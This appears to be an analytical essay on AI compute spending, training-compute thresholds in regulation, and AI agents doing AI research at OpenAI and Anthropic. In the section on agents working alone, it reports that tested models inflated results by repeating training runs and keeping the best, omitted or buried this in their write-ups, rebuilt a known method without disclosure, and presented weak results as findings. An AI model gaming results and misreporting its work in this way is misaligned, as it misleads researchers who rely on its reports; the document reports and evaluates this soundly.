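Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in the table below are estimates based mostly on press reports. Those for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their filings for initial public offerings. Research and development (R&D) includes experiments and final training runs.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
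|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | $8.4 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2024 inference figure for OpenAI comes from reports that Epoch AI collected. For 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported total of $16.3 billion for cloud computing, and Sacra puts inference at $8.4 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for everything else. Epoch AI compiled the figures for the other three companies and calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

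Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Denain and Wu multiplied the estimated computation behind each released model by the likely price of chip time, so the estimates have wide margins of error. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, and models the companies never released.

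By these figures, OpenAI spent about 7% of its 2024 compute budget on final training runs, two thirds on other research and just over a quarter on serving users. How closely this fits Epoch AI's prediction of rough balance depends on what counts as training. OpenAI spent almost four times as much on inference as on final runs, but nearly three times as much on all R&D as on inference. Both ratios are within a factor of ten and so are consistent with the prediction, but a range that wide makes the prediction hard to disprove.

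Training and use overlap. When a company uses a finished model to write training data for the next one, it is running an existing model, but the cost appears under R&D. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference.

### Spending compared with words

When OpenAI's finance chief called practical adoption the company's focus for 2026, inference had already grown from about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 to half in 2025. The plans for 2026 don't suggest that inference will keep taking share from training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount, and Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would be less than a third of the total.

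If both figures are right, inference would account for 28% of the total and leave almost $36 billion for R&D. The figures may be based on different definitions, and the inference projection may be too low for a year in which agents spread quickly. But even if inference cost twice as much as projected, OpenAI would have more than $20 billion left for R&D, well over double what it had in 2025.

The talk of adoption can still be sincere, because teaching staff to use an agent or connecting it to a company's files takes mostly people's time, which a compute budget leaves out. But OpenAI was adding this work to a growing research programme. It calls compute "another gating factor for progress" in its research, so using chips to serve customers leaves it able to run fewer experiments.

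Revenue from customers is supposed to pay for more chips, but during GPT-5's months as flagship, investors were paying for more of OpenAI's next model than users were. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in those months and spent about $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion had to cover staff, marketing and everything else, in a year when R&D compute alone cost about $8 billion.

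Anthropic has come closer to making the cycle work. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds. It made an operating profit that quarter and a loss in the next, partly because of the expensive short-term compute. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that its filing doesn't give the number of tokens it processed or the cost per token. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out the extra cost per task, so they can't do the break-even calculation for Anthropic's models.

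### If large training runs stopped

Large training runs could end because governments forbid them, developers run out of money for them, or developers agree to stop them. Any further progress would then come from existing models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models, according to R&D World.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that inference techniques could substitute for roughly a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute on suitable tasks. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would normally take roughly three to four years. Reasoning models have already achieved part of this gain, and tasks that depend on knowledge or skills the model lacks would benefit much less.

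Using more chips for inference would help for a while. If OpenAI had moved all its 2025 research compute to inference, it could have doubled the computation behind each answer. At the rate OpenAI published for o1 in competition mathematics, that doubling would bring a one-time gain of 9 points. OpenAI's computing capacity also quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it kept growing at that pace and demand did not grow, scores would rise by another 18 points a year. With both gains, a model that started at 60% would reach the maximum score in under two years.

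The gains from search level off in harder settings too. Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how many positions each one searched before a move. Playing strength followed the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for training compute and one for search, so with training fixed, more search could improve play only by a limited amount. Near perfect play, neither training nor search could replace the other.

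In a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an early 2025 post on the consequences of reasoning models, the writer Gwern argues that search raises scores immediately, but a developer soon needs a smarter model to direct it. If searching more positions were enough, he argues, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. In his view, the hardest problems are also the most valuable, so averages over easy ones overstate the benefit of extra inference.

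Forecasters have mostly considered how much inference adds to continued training, rather than whether it could replace training. The post reports that when o3 appeared, Metaculus's forecast for "Strong AGI" moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, and a forecast on the prediction market Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029. Its author also thought AGI might be a year closer. If forecasters had believed that inference could replace training, their forecasts would probably have moved more. But both forecasts had fluctuated before, and some forecasters may have already expected reasoning models.

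Economic gains could continue for much longer than gains in capability, because most firms have barely reorganised their work around the models they already have. The models would slowly go out of date, but search tools and connections to company data would partly make up for that. Mathematicians would also still have many problems to try with existing models.

If developers halted training because they could no longer afford it, they would still hold their contracts for chips. Sacra put Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion in November 2026. Much of the contracted capacity would presumably go to inference, making extra computation cheaper for everyone. A single company that stopped training by choice would probably lose customers, who often use several providers and move work between them after each release. So far there is little sign of a halt caused by cost. OpenAI's planned compute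 bill rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

The effect of a legal halt to training would depend on the compute limits it set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and requiring approval for any run above 10²². MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* discusses this proposal. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁴ operations cost roughly $1 million to $6 million. Firms could still do light fine-tuning under these limits, but nobody could legally train a model like GPT-6 Astra.

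### Rules and forecasts based on training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Forecasters often use the number of training operations to predict what future models will be able to do.

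Both uses miss gains that people make after training. Suppose one model is trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and another with 5 × 10²⁴, a quarter as many. Only the larger model is over the threshold. If a scaffold and longer reasoning improve the smaller model as much as ten times the training compute would, it performs like a plain model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption applies only to the larger model, which is now the weaker system.

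The error is greatest for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. For these, Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra computing at inference could substitute for a 1,000-fold or greater increase in training compute. Some dangerous tasks, such as finding ways to break into software, can be checked this way. They warned that a developer could use a model boosted in this way internally long before it was cheap enough for the public.

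Counting only the final training run adds to the error. It leaves out experiments and the training of any larger model from which the final one was distilled, even though Epoch AI lists distillation among the ways to use more computing power in training and less in inference. A regulator who ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by the computing power of their final runs would probably have put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

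Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* concludes that many ideas in the field need "either an adjustment or an overhaul". For training compute thresholds, adjustment seems better, because training compute still predicts a good deal about a model's performance. Extra inference amplifies the abilities a model gained in training, and weak models such as Pythia gain little from it on hard problems. If all developers use similar scaffolds and reasoning methods, all their models improve and the performance ranking still roughly follows training compute.

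A regulator can also ask about training compute before a model is released, whereas inference compute depends on how much thousands of users later decide to use. Anyone who wants to replace training with inference needs a lot of chips. According to the post on reasoning models, a terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to pay for much output, although smaller models are easier to steal.

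Training compute is a better guide to capability when models differ greatly in it than when they are near the AI Act's threshold. A model trained with 10²³ operations is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁶ on general work, whatever software surrounds it. But if later techniques commonly improve a model as much as ten times more training compute would, training compute can't reliably show whether a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is more capable than one trained with 5 × 10²⁴. The Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. To help it decide which ones, evaluators could test models with good tools and far more inference than ordinary users can afford. Villalobos and Atkinson recommended such tests in 2023 as a way to see which capabilities would later become cheap enough for everyone.

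## Using existing models to build the next ones

Training new models and using existing ones compete for chips, but better use of an existing model can also make the next training run cheaper or more successful. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use finished models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next ones.

### How use feeds training

To improve a model, researchers have to think of a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and add the changes that work to a core training run. OpenAI pointed out in its September 2026 account of this work that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

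Agents do most of their work in the middle of the research process. When OpenAI sorted its research agents' output by activity, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

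An agent can also carry out a whole stage of training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a short prompt, chose the settings and chips, and ran the post-training script. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention it. Sol's work was useful engineering, not the invention of a training method.

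Existing models can also make training data, if a developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. In the earlier example, a third of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. A second, equally strict check would leave only about one wrong answer for every 200 right ones, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first.

Finally, using existing models exposes weaknesses that developers can address in training. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

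The two routes are therefore partly complementary. A better training method that an agent helps to find improves a model's abilities only when someone trains a model with it, and that model is then a better agent. Some of the agents' work is useful without a new training run. The newsletter post *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes how Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, wrote software for OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a model, the software ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had written, which could make existing models cheaper to run.

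### What OpenAI has measured

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November the company published a second set of measurements, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises.

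| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time for each human workday | 3.1 workdays, mid-August | 5.7 workdays, October |
| Median researcher's use of agents per day | Over $600, mid-August | About $2,400, October |
| Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention | 23%, March | 46%, October |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13%, March | 35%, October |

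An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Four agents running for six hours each add up to three agent-workdays, even if the researcher hardly looked at them. The mid-August figure of 3.1 means about 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this includes agents started by other agents. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Before June, the organisation's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

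OpenAI values agent use at the prices it charges outside developers, so its own cost is presumably lower. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in roughly two months, which fits the estimate by Epoch AI's Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users are far above the median, and one researcher in ten was already using more than $7,000 worth of agents a day in August.

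At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use $600,000 of computation. If OpenAI had 2,000 such researchers (an invented number), they would use $1.2 billion a year, compared with the almost $36 billion that its 2026 plans seem to leave for R&D compute. Agents probably don't yet take many chips away from experiments and training runs, but if their use kept doubling every month, it would reach $36 billion a year in about five months.

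The success rates are a better guide to whether the agents are useful. By the earlier rule about checking time, delegating a three-hour task in March saved time only if checking the answer took less than about 41 minutes. By October the limit was 83 minutes. The true limits may be higher, since an agent that needs one correction can still save most of the time a task would take. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

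OpenAI warns that its researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, raising the share of checks from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could therefore come from people learning what to delegate, which would still be a gain from better use but wouldn't show that the models had become more capable.

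The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with unclear outcomes. Research tasks with unclear outcomes probably differ from the rest and may well be harder.

### Why activity is a poor measure of progress

An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much running time as one that spends six hours finding a better training method. Spending can also rise because people choose a more expensive model or a higher effort setting. Between August and October, median spending quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. An hour of agent time seems to have become about twice as expensive, although this estimate is rough because it compares a median with an average.

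Lines of code are even harder to interpret, because a good researcher may solve in 50 lines what an agent solves in 500, and someone has to maintain the extra code. In OpenAI's interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. The number of experiments is a somewhat better measure. By August, experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power than before.

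OpenAI doesn't expect research to speed up in proportion to these figures. It says that as agents take over some tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which will become the bottlenecks, and that a shortage of compute may also matter more. As in ordinary software work, faster coding doesn't speed up the other steps. If writing code takes four of the ten days needed to test an idea, even instant coding leaves six days of training runs and analysis. Researchers could test more ideas at once, but only if they had enough chips.

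John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made the same point in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He said that a model may write far more code than a person, but that this "doesn't make you 100X more productive" because poor judgement and weak self-checking still hold the work back.

In one of its own surveys, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that six people with agents would match ten without them, so agents would raise each person's output by about two thirds. People are not very good at answering questions like this, but two thirds is much more believable than the several-fold increase that running time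 might suggest.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure progress directly. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

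METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, the rate of progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one, instead of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the faster rate lasted, a company would make almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

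### When agents do the research alone

Much of what agents contribute at OpenAI depends on people setting the tasks and judging the results. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well agents do without that help.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new post-training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI scored them by the share of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline that their methods achieved.

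Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement by a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing the methods at similar training times and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A researcher who delegates a project like this has to check everything, which uses up much of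 the time the agent was supposed to save.

SDPO is only one method, and it was a demanding standard because it is a published success and most human ideas for new training methods fail too. But the agents had trouble with more than coming up with ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably learned about SDPO in training, but still didn't match it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

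Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended questions, taking the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

More computation would probably not have helped the two agents, since both finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Each abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. A verifier's objections are of limited use when the model can't act on them. AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance,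 but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. The scaffold is less likely to explain the poor results, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's 46%. A week-long project might contain 13 tasks of about three hours each. If an agent had to get every one right alone, with a 46% chance each time, it would finish about one project in 24,000. If a researcher noticed and corrected each failure, the same agent could do close to half the tasks and the project would still get finished. Real agents can sometimes fix their own mistakes, so their odds are better than this, but the example shows how an agent can be very useful as an assistant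 even if it is hopeless at doing research independently.

These tests may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### What a new model adds

On 5 September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. Liberty quotes the post and concludes that an organisation's advantage is something like the quality of its model multiplied by how well it uses it.

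If Sottiaux is right, a new model increased how much people gained from using AI. OpenAI's staff were already among the heaviest users of coding agents, so discovering what agents were for can't explain the whole gain. But he was talking about only some plans, not all research, and he was promoting a product that runs on Astra. He also didn't compare the teams' results with what they would have done using the older model.

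For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, and it measured human time rather than the cost of the model. Even so, it is stronger evidence than Sottiaux's post for the claim that a better model makes the same person more productive.

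*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI's help with building AI as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each kind of work. Help with a given kind of work starts slowly, grows quickly once models become good enough, and then levels off. Better use can move a company up the curves for work its current model is already good enough to help with, such as debugging, while a new model can help with other kinds of work.

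In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. It isn't clear how much of those insights came from Codex. If the account is accurate, agents had begun to contribute to a part of research where they had previously done little.

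If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol and used only that model to help build a successor, Sol could have written and debugged most of the code, monitored the training runs, and applied known post-training methods. It could also have tuned anything with a clear numerical target and produced data in fields where a program can check the answers. The two experiments suggest that people would still have had to choose the research questions, decide when an approach had failed, and check whether a reported improvement was real. Researchers could have become faster for a while as they learned to delegate, but those three jobs and the supply of chips would increasingly have limited the pace of progress.
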